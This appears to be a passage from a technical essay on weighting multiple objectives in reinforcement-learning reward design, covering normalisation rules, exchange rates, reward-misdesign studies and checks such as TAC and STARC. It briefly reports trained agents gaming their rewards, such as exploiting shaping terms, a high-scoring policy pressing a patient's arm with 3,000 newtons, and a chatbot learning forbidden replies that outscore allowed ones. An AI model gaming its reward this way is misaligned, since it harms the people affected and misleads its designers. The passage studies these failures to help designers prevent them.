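All these rules depend on which options are listed. With equal weights and range scaling, adding a Reckless policy made the warehouse robot switch from Careful to Fast. The robot still switches if Reckless scores 0.95 for delivery but only 0.10 for safety, because Fast then averages 0.95 and Careful 0.76. Yet nobody would choose that Reckless policy unless a unit of delivery were worth about 17 units of safety.

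Other rules don't prevent the switch. The table shows the weight each rule puts on a unit of raw safety relative to a unit of raw delivery, if all policies on the list are equally likely. The robot picks Careful when this relative weight is between 12 and 80, and it always picks Fast in the last column.

| | Three policies | With Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 23 | 0.83 |
| Mean to maximum | 29 | 1.2 |
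| Equal variance | 22 | 0.78 |

With rules that use averages, giving Reckless a low probability can reduce the effect. If the other three policies are equally likely, mean to maximum picks Careful again when the probability of Reckless is below about 2%, and equal variance does so below about 0.05%. Range scaling ignores probabilities, so it picks Fast whenever Reckless is on the list.

Armstrong (2019), in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, tries to exclude senseless options by replacing the random policy with a *random dictator*, which picks one objective at random and follows the best policy for it. The divisor becomes the gap between an objective's best score and its average score under this dictator. This excludes options that are best for no objective, but Reckless is the best policy for delivery, so the robot still switches to Fast.

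The random dictator also counts probabilities twice. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to one theory and 10% to another, and the best option under each is the worst under the other. The dictator usually follows the likelier theory, so that theory's values are divided by 0.1 and its rival's by 0.9. After multiplying by the credences, the likelier theory has 81 times as much weight as its rival, instead of 9 times.

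One could instead rescale within each decision, using only the options on offer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that this leads to choices that go round in circles. In their example, someone is unsure which of three theories is right, and each theory ranks the options A, B and C differently:

| Theory | Credence | Best option | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | C | B | A |
| S | 30% | A | C | B |
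| T | 30% | B | A | C |

With only two options, every rule of this kind treats a theory that narrowly prefers one of them the same as a theory that strongly prefers it, so the option with more credence behind it wins. Pairwise choices can then form a cycle. For example, B can beat A with 70% of the credence, C can beat B with 70%, and A can beat C with 60%.

They therefore recommend setting the scale once, over every decision an agent might ever face, weighted by how likely each seemed before the agent learned anything about the world. They admit this is hard to calculate, but say they are describing what makes a choice right, not how to make one, which does little to help a designer who needs a number.

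Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give separate axioms for two forms of range scaling. One scales over only the available options and ignores preferences about the rest. The other scales over every possible option, so making one unavailable never changes the ranking of those that remain. They prove that no rule can fully combine these two advantages while meeting their basic requirements for rationality, fairness and respect for unanimous preferences.

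An example from the economist David Pearce shows why unavailable options can matter. Five kindergarten children face two plans. Under plan x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under plan y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale each child's utility from 0 to 1 over these two plans alone, four children each gain a full unit from x and one loses a full unit, so x wins. If we also include plans in which each of the other children would die, an extra toy is worth only a tiny fraction of a unit, and y wins easily.

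Adding the Reckless policy likewise shows that the robot's safety scores of 0.97 and 0.995 are close together compared with how bad safety could be, so the switch to Fast isn't obviously a mistake. If every score from 0 to 1 is possible for both objectives, the raw scores are already range-scaled, and Fast wins on those too. Which ranking is right depends on whether going from 0.10 to 1.00 in safety matters as much as going from 0.20 to 0.95 in delivery. Range scaling assumes that it does, without evidence of anyone's preferences.

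### Before or after learning the facts

The scale can also depend on when one sets it. In a comment on Armstrong's 2019 post, Wei Dai gives the example of someone who doesn't know how big the universe is. Suppose that under total utilitarianism 1 unit of value is at stake in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one, and that both are equally likely. Range scaling then divides by the expected stakes, 500.5. After scaling, the stakes under total utilitarianism are about twice those under a theory whose stakes don't depend on size if the universe turns out to be large, and about one five-hundredth of them if it turns out to be small. Learning the universe's size can therefore lead someone to devote nearly all of their efforts to one theory, or almost none.

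Setting a new scale after the discovery would restore equal stakes, but then total utilitarianism could never imply that more is at stake in a large universe. Armstrong suggests a separate scale for each possible size of universe, and notes that this would give total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

### The incentive to exaggerate

People may misreport their preferences if they know how a rule will combine them. Suppose three friends are choosing a holiday by adding range-scaled utilities.

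| | Beach | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Carol | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1 |

The city wins. If Alice pretends that the city is as bad as the mountains, the city's total falls to 1.6 and she gets the beach. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) call such exaggeration "extremization". The same lie would work here under equal variance, and Armstrong notes that any such rule can reward lying in some situation. He adds that equal variance offers some protection against lying when people don't know one another's preferences.

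Lying need not lead to terrible results. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* considers people who divide goods by this rule and may report any utilities of a standard shape. One stable outcome is the division a competitive market would produce if everyone had the same income.

The people who define a reward component can push its scores to the extremes, even by accident. For example, a safety score that only records pass or fail gives every case a 0 or a 1, so range scaling treats a narrow failure the same as a catastrophe.

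### When one objective has more at stake

One can reject giving theories equal say altogether. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. On this view, if a theory implies that little is at stake, the calculation should reflect that.

They reply that a common scale can have different purposes. It might describe how two theories really compare, and the three philosophers disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to that. It might also be a deliberate correction, to stop a very unlikely theory from controlling every decision because it makes enormous claims, or a practical substitute when no true comparison exists. They think equal say is clearly relevant to the last two purposes. They add that a scale set over all decisions lets the stakes vary between decisions, so telling a lie can matter a great deal to a follower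 of Kant and very little to a utilitarian.

These replies are strongest when nobody can make the comparison. Even then, they support only some limit on extreme claims, which a cap on any one theory's influence would also provide. They don't show that total stakes should be equal. The replies are weaker for delivery and safety, which are two aims of one designer. If all the available policies are almost equally safe, the designer may be right to choose mainly by delivery, just as a mine owner can ignore a mineral whose output hardly varies. Giving safety equal influence would then magnify differences that the designer doesn't care about.

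### Asking for the exchange rate

A common scale can also be based on something that both objectives can be exchanged for, rather than on statistics. Paul Christiano, in a comment on Armstrong's earlier post, proposes that a dollar should have the same value under every theory, so that behaviour doesn't depend on far-fetched possibilities. He notes that this causes a problem if a theory gives diminishing value to money. When such a theory gets few dollars, each extra dollar is worth more to it, so equalising the dollar's value lowers the theory's weight. It then gets even fewer dollars, until it has none. He concludes that the idea may suit learning someone's values but not moral uncertainty.

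Comparing benefits in dollars can also give a different answer from range scaling. Peitler and Schlag give the example of a company that sells to students and adults. Charging students $20 and adults $35 gives them benefits worth $10,000 and $61,250. A single price of $30 changes these to $2,500 and $80,000, so the dollar total rises. Range scaling assigns 0 to no benefit and 1 to the benefit at the lowest possible price, so students fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults rise from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are the same size, range scaling favours separate prices. The higher dollar total would be a persuasive reason to choose the single price if adults compensated students for their loss, but they usually don't.

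Money is not a neutral unit either. In a simple case based on their proof, Alice would trade three coins for an apple, Bob would trade two apples for a coin, and the choice is between giving Alice an apple and giving Bob two coins. Measured in coins, Alice's gain is worth three and Bob's is worth two, so Alice should get the apple. Measuring in apples reverses the decision, because Alice's gain is then worth one and Bob's is worth four.

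*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) uses the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. This unit comes from perception and doesn't depend on a list of options, but using it means assuming that all barely noticeable improvements matter equally.

The remaining possibility is to ask whoever has to decide. Börgers and Choo show that, when people's preferences are sufficiently distinct, a consistent planner's choices reveal an exchange rate between any two people's preferences. Their method describes the planner's judgement but doesn't assess whether it is correct. It also assumes that the planner has a judgement stable enough to produce consistent choices.

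The robot's designer would also have to understand how many injuries a hundredth of a point of safety represents, and be willing to trade safety for delivery at the same rate along the whole scale. But the designer doesn't need a precise rate, because any rate between 12 and 80 units of delivery per unit of safety selects Careful.

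## How can a designer check and secure the intended trade-off?

A designer may know that one unit of safety should count as much as 12 to 80 units of delivery, and still write a reward with a very different ratio. Two 2023 studies measured how often specialists made such mistakes when writing rewards by hand.

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars and developed eight checks for their rewards. Nine of the papers gave enough detail, mostly after correspondence with their authors, to compare the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return.

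The other two ranked the parked car above a certain crash, but they still allowed far too much risk. The researchers roughly estimated that, under the stricter one, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States and still count as acceptable. These figures describe the rewards as written, without discounting, rather than how any trained car drove. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply.

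All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a study from the same year in which 30 people with reinforcement learning experience did this for an hour. Their task was to get an agent in a small grid to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose one reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

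Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed when food and water were in opposite corners, mainly because they ranked the states by how good they were and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 at almost every step, even though the order of the rewards looks sensible.

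Participants also fitted their rewards to one training set-up through trial and error. Of 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Good behaviour from one trained agent is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right.

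Since then, language models have taken over much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, receives feedback on the agent trained with it, and revises it. On two tasks where a simulated humanoid should walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both from the research team, but hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was itself faulty. On a task of scratching a patient's itch, one high-scoring policy pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

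Describing the goal in more detail doesn't reliably help a language model write a better reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that reward functions written from an extremely detailed description of the intended reward were often no better aligned with it than those written without any description.

### Checks before training

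The quickest check is to calculate the exchange rates. For each component, the designer multiplies one real-world unit, such as one collision or one minute of delay, by the component's weight. If the program divides the component by a range or standard deviation, the designer divides by it too. The ratio of any two results is the exchange rate between those components.

Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists published reward functions for driving, including one from 2019 that gives −10 for a collision, 0.5 for overtaking another car, and (v − 40)/40 at each step for a speed v between 40 and 80 km/h. A collision therefore cancels the reward from 20 overtakings, or from ten steps at 80 km/h, and few people would accept those trade-offs if they saw them written out. If a collision ends the drive, the car also loses the rewards it would have received later.

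Discounting also affects the trade-off, because it gives later rewards less weight than immediate ones. Driving programs often use steps of a tenth of a second. Knox calculates that, at γ = 0.99, a reward then falls to 10% of its weight after 23 seconds. A crash one minute away counts for 0.24% as much as an immediate one.

The next check compares whole trajectories, meaning runs from start to finish. The designer picks a few that any sensible person would rank in the same order, then checks whether each run's total reward, or return, gives that order. In Knox's example, a car gets 1 for each of four steps of progress and then −1 for crashing, so its return is 3. A parked car's return is 0, so the reward function ranks crashing above staying parked.

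Even a reward that ranks certain outcomes correctly can accept too much risk, which one can test with a *point of indifference*. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If p is the chance of success, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. This reward favours driving even if nearly one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance that people can judge:

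kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

The 0.5 is included because the car crashes halfway through the trip. For trips of 10 km, the result is 55 km per crash. A designer who wants at least 500,000 km per crash would need a penalty of about 500,000 instead of 50, and the training program must then keep that penalty unchanged. Knox warns about clipping, using the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If these rewards were clipped to −1 and 1, the agent would accept a crash on almost every second trip.

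### A score for agreement with a person's rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of trajectories into a single score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC). A person ranks pairs of trajectories, or of gambles over trajectories, and a program ranks the same pairs by their expected returns. The score is

TAC = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

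where P is the number of pairs ranked the same way by both and Q the number ranked in opposite ways. X counts the pairs that only the reward treats as ties, and Y those that only the person does. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the driving example, we can compare four options: success, staying parked, a crash, and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The reward and most people agree on the other five pairs, so the score, which is agreements minus disagreements divided by the number of pairs, is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Because all pairs count equally, the score can be fairly high even when the reward gets the most important pair wrong.

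In an experiment, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the task with food and water. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. The test favoured the score, because the score relied on an "expert" ranking that came from the task's true measure of success.

A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used rankings by a human expert and a harder task, in which designers set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the TAC, and 20% if not. The two groups had only six and five people, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. Designers who saw the TAC still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

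Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the TAC, so a designer who trains with a KL penalty or an entropy bonus has to check the overall scale separately.

### Checks during and after training

During training, a program should record each reward component's average, spread, share of cases at the maximum, and covariance with the total. These records can reveal a saturated safety score or a sudden rise in the spread of friendliness, even if the total keeps rising. If the designer has added shaping rewards to speed up learning, Knox recommends plotting the return with and without them. An agent that improves only on the return that includes them is probably exploiting the shaping.

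Some automated systems use such records. Eureka, one of those compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, trains a policy on each of several candidate rewards and keeps the best candidate. A language model then revises that reward, using a record of how each of its components changed during training. The benchmark's results also suggest that videos are a poor substitute for measurements. Human ratings of whether the agent had completed its task correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on the tasks with patients, where success can depend on forces that a video doesn't show.

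The last check is to train with several sets of weights and compare the results in real units, such as deliveries and injuries. This traces part of the Pareto front, so the designer can choose a result instead of guessing a weight. Badly spaced weights can miss a policy. Suppose the warehouse robot's designer tries safety weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the rest of the weight on delivery. At 0.9, the ratio of safety to delivery is 9, and the robot still picks Fast. At 1, only safety counts, and it picks Slow. These weights miss Careful, which wins between ratios of 12 and 80. Doubling the ratio each time, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, finds it at 16. Each setting needs its own training run, ideally several, because runs with the same weights can differ.

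### The distance between two reward functions

A designer can't tell whether a revised reward sets a different task or only writes the old one differently by subtracting one set of numbers from the other. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but keeps the order of policies. A tiny reward and its negative are numerically close, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignore differences of this harmless kind. The calculation has three steps:

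1. Remove shaping. One way is to pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and replace each reward by the average of r − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states s′, where V is the value under that policy. The result is the action's advantage. Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, or by how they divide an action's average reward among its outcomes, give the same advantages.
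2. Remove scale, by dividing all the advantages by their overall size, for example the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For example, we can treat the robot's three policies as actions in a single-choice task and compare two rewards. The first adds delivery and safety with equal weights, and the second gives safety 20 times the weight of delivery.

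| | Fast | Careful | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.87 | 1.595 | 1.20 |
| After steps 1 and 2 | 0.66 | 0.08 | −0.75 |
| Safety weighted 20 times | 20.3 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| After steps 1 and 2 | −0.15 | 0.77 | −0.62 |

The distance between the second and fourth rows is about 1.07, on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 2 means opposite rewards. Multiplying the first reward by ten and adding 5 would produce a reward at distance 0 from the original.

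Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance between two rewards guarantees a small worst-case regret, which is how much one can lose on one reward by improving a policy according to the other. They also prove that a large distance means a large loss is possible. An older distance called EPIC also removes shaping and scale, but they show that it provides neither guarantee. However, EPIC can be computed without knowing how the environment responds to actions, while STARC distances require that knowledge and can change when the environment changes. The distance between two rewards doesn't show which is right, so this check only helps if the designer already trusts one of them.

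### Limits with a learned multiplier

Besides checking the weights, a designer can choose a method that depends less on them. The most familiar is a constraint. Instead of weighting safety, the robot's designer asks for as much delivery as possible while average safety stays at or above a limit c. The program maximises

V_delivery + λ(V_safety − c)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as training proceeds:

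λ ← max(0, λ + α(c − V_safety)),

where α is a small step size. If safety is below the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more. If safety is above it, λ falls.

If the robot may mix policies, by following one on some days and another on others, we can work out where this process settles.

| Limit on average safety | Best mixture | Delivery | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60% Fast, 40% Careful | 0.78 | 12 |
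| 0.99 | 20% Fast, 80% Careful | 0.66 | 12 |
| 0.998 | 40% Careful, 60% Slow | 0.36 | 80 |

The multiplier λ is the exchange rate between safety and delivery, and the program finds it for the designer. Multiplying every safety score and the limit by ten cuts λ to a tenth and leaves the behaviour unchanged. But the designer still influences the trade-off by choosing the limit, and a small increase from 0.99 to 0.998 raises λ from 12 units of delivery per unit of safety to 80. If the program keeps renormalising the safety scores during training, the meaning of a limit of 0.99 also keeps changing.

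Constraints can also fail. Neither Fast nor Careful meets a safety limit of 0.99 exactly, so λ hovers around 12 and the learner switches between them. Average safety over training meets the limit, but training may stop on Fast, which doesn't. If no policy can reach the limit, λ keeps growing until delivery has almost no effect on what the robot learns. Once safety meets the limit, the constraint gives no incentive to improve it further, even when doing so would barely reduce delivery.

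### Thresholds and priority orders

A stricter method compares objectives in order of priority. The robot could first compare policies by safety, treating all scores at or above a threshold as equal, and use delivery only to break ties. With a threshold of 0.99, Careful and Slow tie on safety, so the robot chooses Careful for its higher delivery score. Giving one reward only when another condition is met, such as rewarding brevity only when the output is correct, is a less strict version of this method.

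The order needs no common unit, but the threshold now sets the trade-off, as the weights did before. Raising it from 0.97 to 0.996 changes the robot's choice from Fast to Slow. Learned values are also noisy. If two policies both fall just short of the threshold, a random error of 0.0001 in their estimated safety can determine which one is chosen, however much they differ in delivery.

*Tiered Reward*, by Zhou, Raman and colleagues, builds a priority order into an ordinary reward. It considers tasks with goals to reach and obstacles to avoid, both of which end the task. One policy *dominates* another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and at most as likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly better on one of the two. A reward that only ranks goals above ordinary states and ordinary states above obstacles can still make a dominated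 policy optimal. In a small textbook grid where lava is the obstacle, the researchers drew 1,000 random rewards with this ranking. For 90.5% of them, the optimal policy was dominated by another.

They prove that the following condition rules this out in every environment:

r_obstacle < r_ordinary/(1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term is the return from wandering forever. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 for each ordinary step, it is −10, so the penalty for hitting an obstacle must be greater than 10. If the penalty were only 5, an agent that couldn't easily reach the goal would get a higher return by ending the episode in the lava than by wandering.

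The condition guarantees a sensible policy but does not determine which one. Suppose the goal gives 0, and the agent can either wander forever or take a gamble that leads immediately to the goal or the lava. If lava gives −11, gambling is better than wandering as long as the risk of lava is below 91%. If lava gives −1,000, the risk has to be below 1%. Both rewards satisfy the condition, so the designer still needs a point of indifference to choose between them.

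With more than three tiers, Zhou and colleagues require all rewards to be zero or negative, with each tier's penalty more than 1/(1 − γ) times that of the tier above it. The penalties grow quickly with each tier, and in one six-tier example the rewards range from 0 at the goal to about −17,000 in the worst tier. Their agents learned quickly with such rewards in tests, but clipping or squashing the rewards could break the inequalities that the guarantee depends on.

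### Protecting the objective that is doing worst

With a threshold, an objective has priority until it reaches a set level, and further gains then count for nothing. A *concave* function makes this change gradual, because each further gain on an objective adds less than the one before. Applying such a function to each objective and then adding the results favours whichever objective is doing badly.

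Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert explored this idea because they wanted an agent to avoid losses more than it seeks gains, without refusing to act whenever every option involves some loss. In a toy task where an agent carries bottles that break if dropped, theirs learned faster than one with a threshold. One function of this kind, called SFELLA, is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

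A score of 2 becomes 1.10, while a score of −2 becomes −6.39. The table compares two options: one that scores 5 on one objective and −2 on the other, and a balanced one that scores 0.5 on both.

| | Scores 5 and −2 | Scores 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| SFELLA | −4.60 | 0.81 |
| SFELLA, all scores divided by 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| SFELLA, 2 added to second objective | 1.79 | 1.66 |

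SFELLA picks the balanced option in the original units. Dividing every score by ten makes it pick the other option, because the function is almost a straight line near zero. Adding 2 to both options' scores on the second objective also reverses the choice, because the score of −2 becomes 0 and no longer counts as a loss. Neither change would alter the choice made by a plain sum. A concave function is therefore more sensitive to scale than the weights it replaces, and the designer has to choose a meaningful zero for each objective as well as a unit. Smith and colleagues themselves call some relative scale between objectives "unavoidable".

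Large losses can also destabilise training, since the function turns a score of −10 into about −22,000. As with squashing, it matters when the program applies the function. One comment on the post by Smith and colleagues points out that transforming the reward at every step is more cautious than transforming the long-run values, but slows learning.

### Preferences as limits on policy change

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind introduced MO-MPO, a method that expresses priorities as limits on how far each objective may move the policy. It keeps a separate estimate Q_k(a) of how good each action a is for objective k. At every update, each objective proposes its own improved policy,

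q_k(a) ∝ π_old(a) exp(Q_k(a)/η_k),

where π_old is the current policy and the program chooses the temperature η_k so that the KL divergence between the proposal and π_old, averaged over situations, equals a limit ε_k. The new policy is then a compromise that stays as close as possible to all the proposals.

Multiplying an objective's rewards by ten also raises its temperature tenfold, so its proposal stays the same. Priority therefore depends on the limit ε_k, not on the scale of the rewards. Suppose two actions each have a probability of 50%, and the first is better for safety while the second is better for delivery. With a limit of 0.1, safety's proposal gives the first action 72%. With a limit of 0.01, delivery's proposal gives the second action 57% and the first 43%. The compromise averages the two proposals, which raises the first action's probability to about 57%.

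The designer still has to choose the relative scale of the objectives, now by setting the limits, which are harder to interpret than an exchange rate. A limit controls how strongly an objective influences each update, but the designer can't work out from it how many deliveries the robot will give up to avoid an injury. Like dividing by a standard deviation, the method can also magnify tiny differences between almost equally safe actions, even if those differences are only estimation errors.

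### Weights fitted to examples

The designer can also compare examples and let a program work out the weights from those judgements. If the robot's designer prefers Careful to both Fast and Slow, the safety weight must be between 12 and 80 times the delivery weight. Asking whether the designer would give up 0.4 of delivery for 0.01 of safety narrows this range. If they would, the ratio is at least 40, and if they wouldn't, it is at most 40.

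Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this process in a method called EARS. Language models first propose a few measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the severity of a lockdown, and guess the range of each. The program then invents outcomes within those ranges and asks a person or a language model which of two is better. It can look for weights w that satisfy

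w · (features of the better outcome − features of the worse one) ≥ ε

for every answer, with a cap on the total size of the weights. It asks next about the pair on which the weights that still fit disagree most. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

In simulated pandemic control, insulin dosing and motorway driving, these rewards agreed with the intended ones better than rewards that a language model wrote directly. They still depend on a choice of scale, through the guessed ranges. If the range for critical cases is a hundred times too wide, most questions concern disasters that will never happen, and the trade-offs a person would accept between disasters may not apply to ordinary days. The margin ε and the cap also set the overall size of the reward, which the answers don't determine and which matters when there is a KL penalty.

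OpenAI used a similar approach for chatbot safety in 2024, under the name *rule-based rewards*. A language model grades each reply on simple statements, such as whether the reply apologises or lectures the user. The total reward is

R = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the grades. The program has example replies to each prompt, ranked from ideal to unacceptable, and picks the weights that minimise the average of

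max(0, 1 − (R_better − R_worse))

over pairs of them. A pair adds nothing to this loss once the better reply leads by at least 1 point.

Rewards here are measured in helpfulness points, since the weight on the helpfulness score stays fixed at 1. If the example replies differ by at most 3 points in helpfulness, a penalty of 4 for a forbidden reply is enough to rank every pair correctly with the required margin. But if the chatbot later learns to write forbidden replies that score 6 points higher on helpfulness than allowed ones, their total reward will be 2 points higher even after the penalty, although the weights still rank every original example as intended. The designer would then need to rank some of the new replies and fit the weights again.
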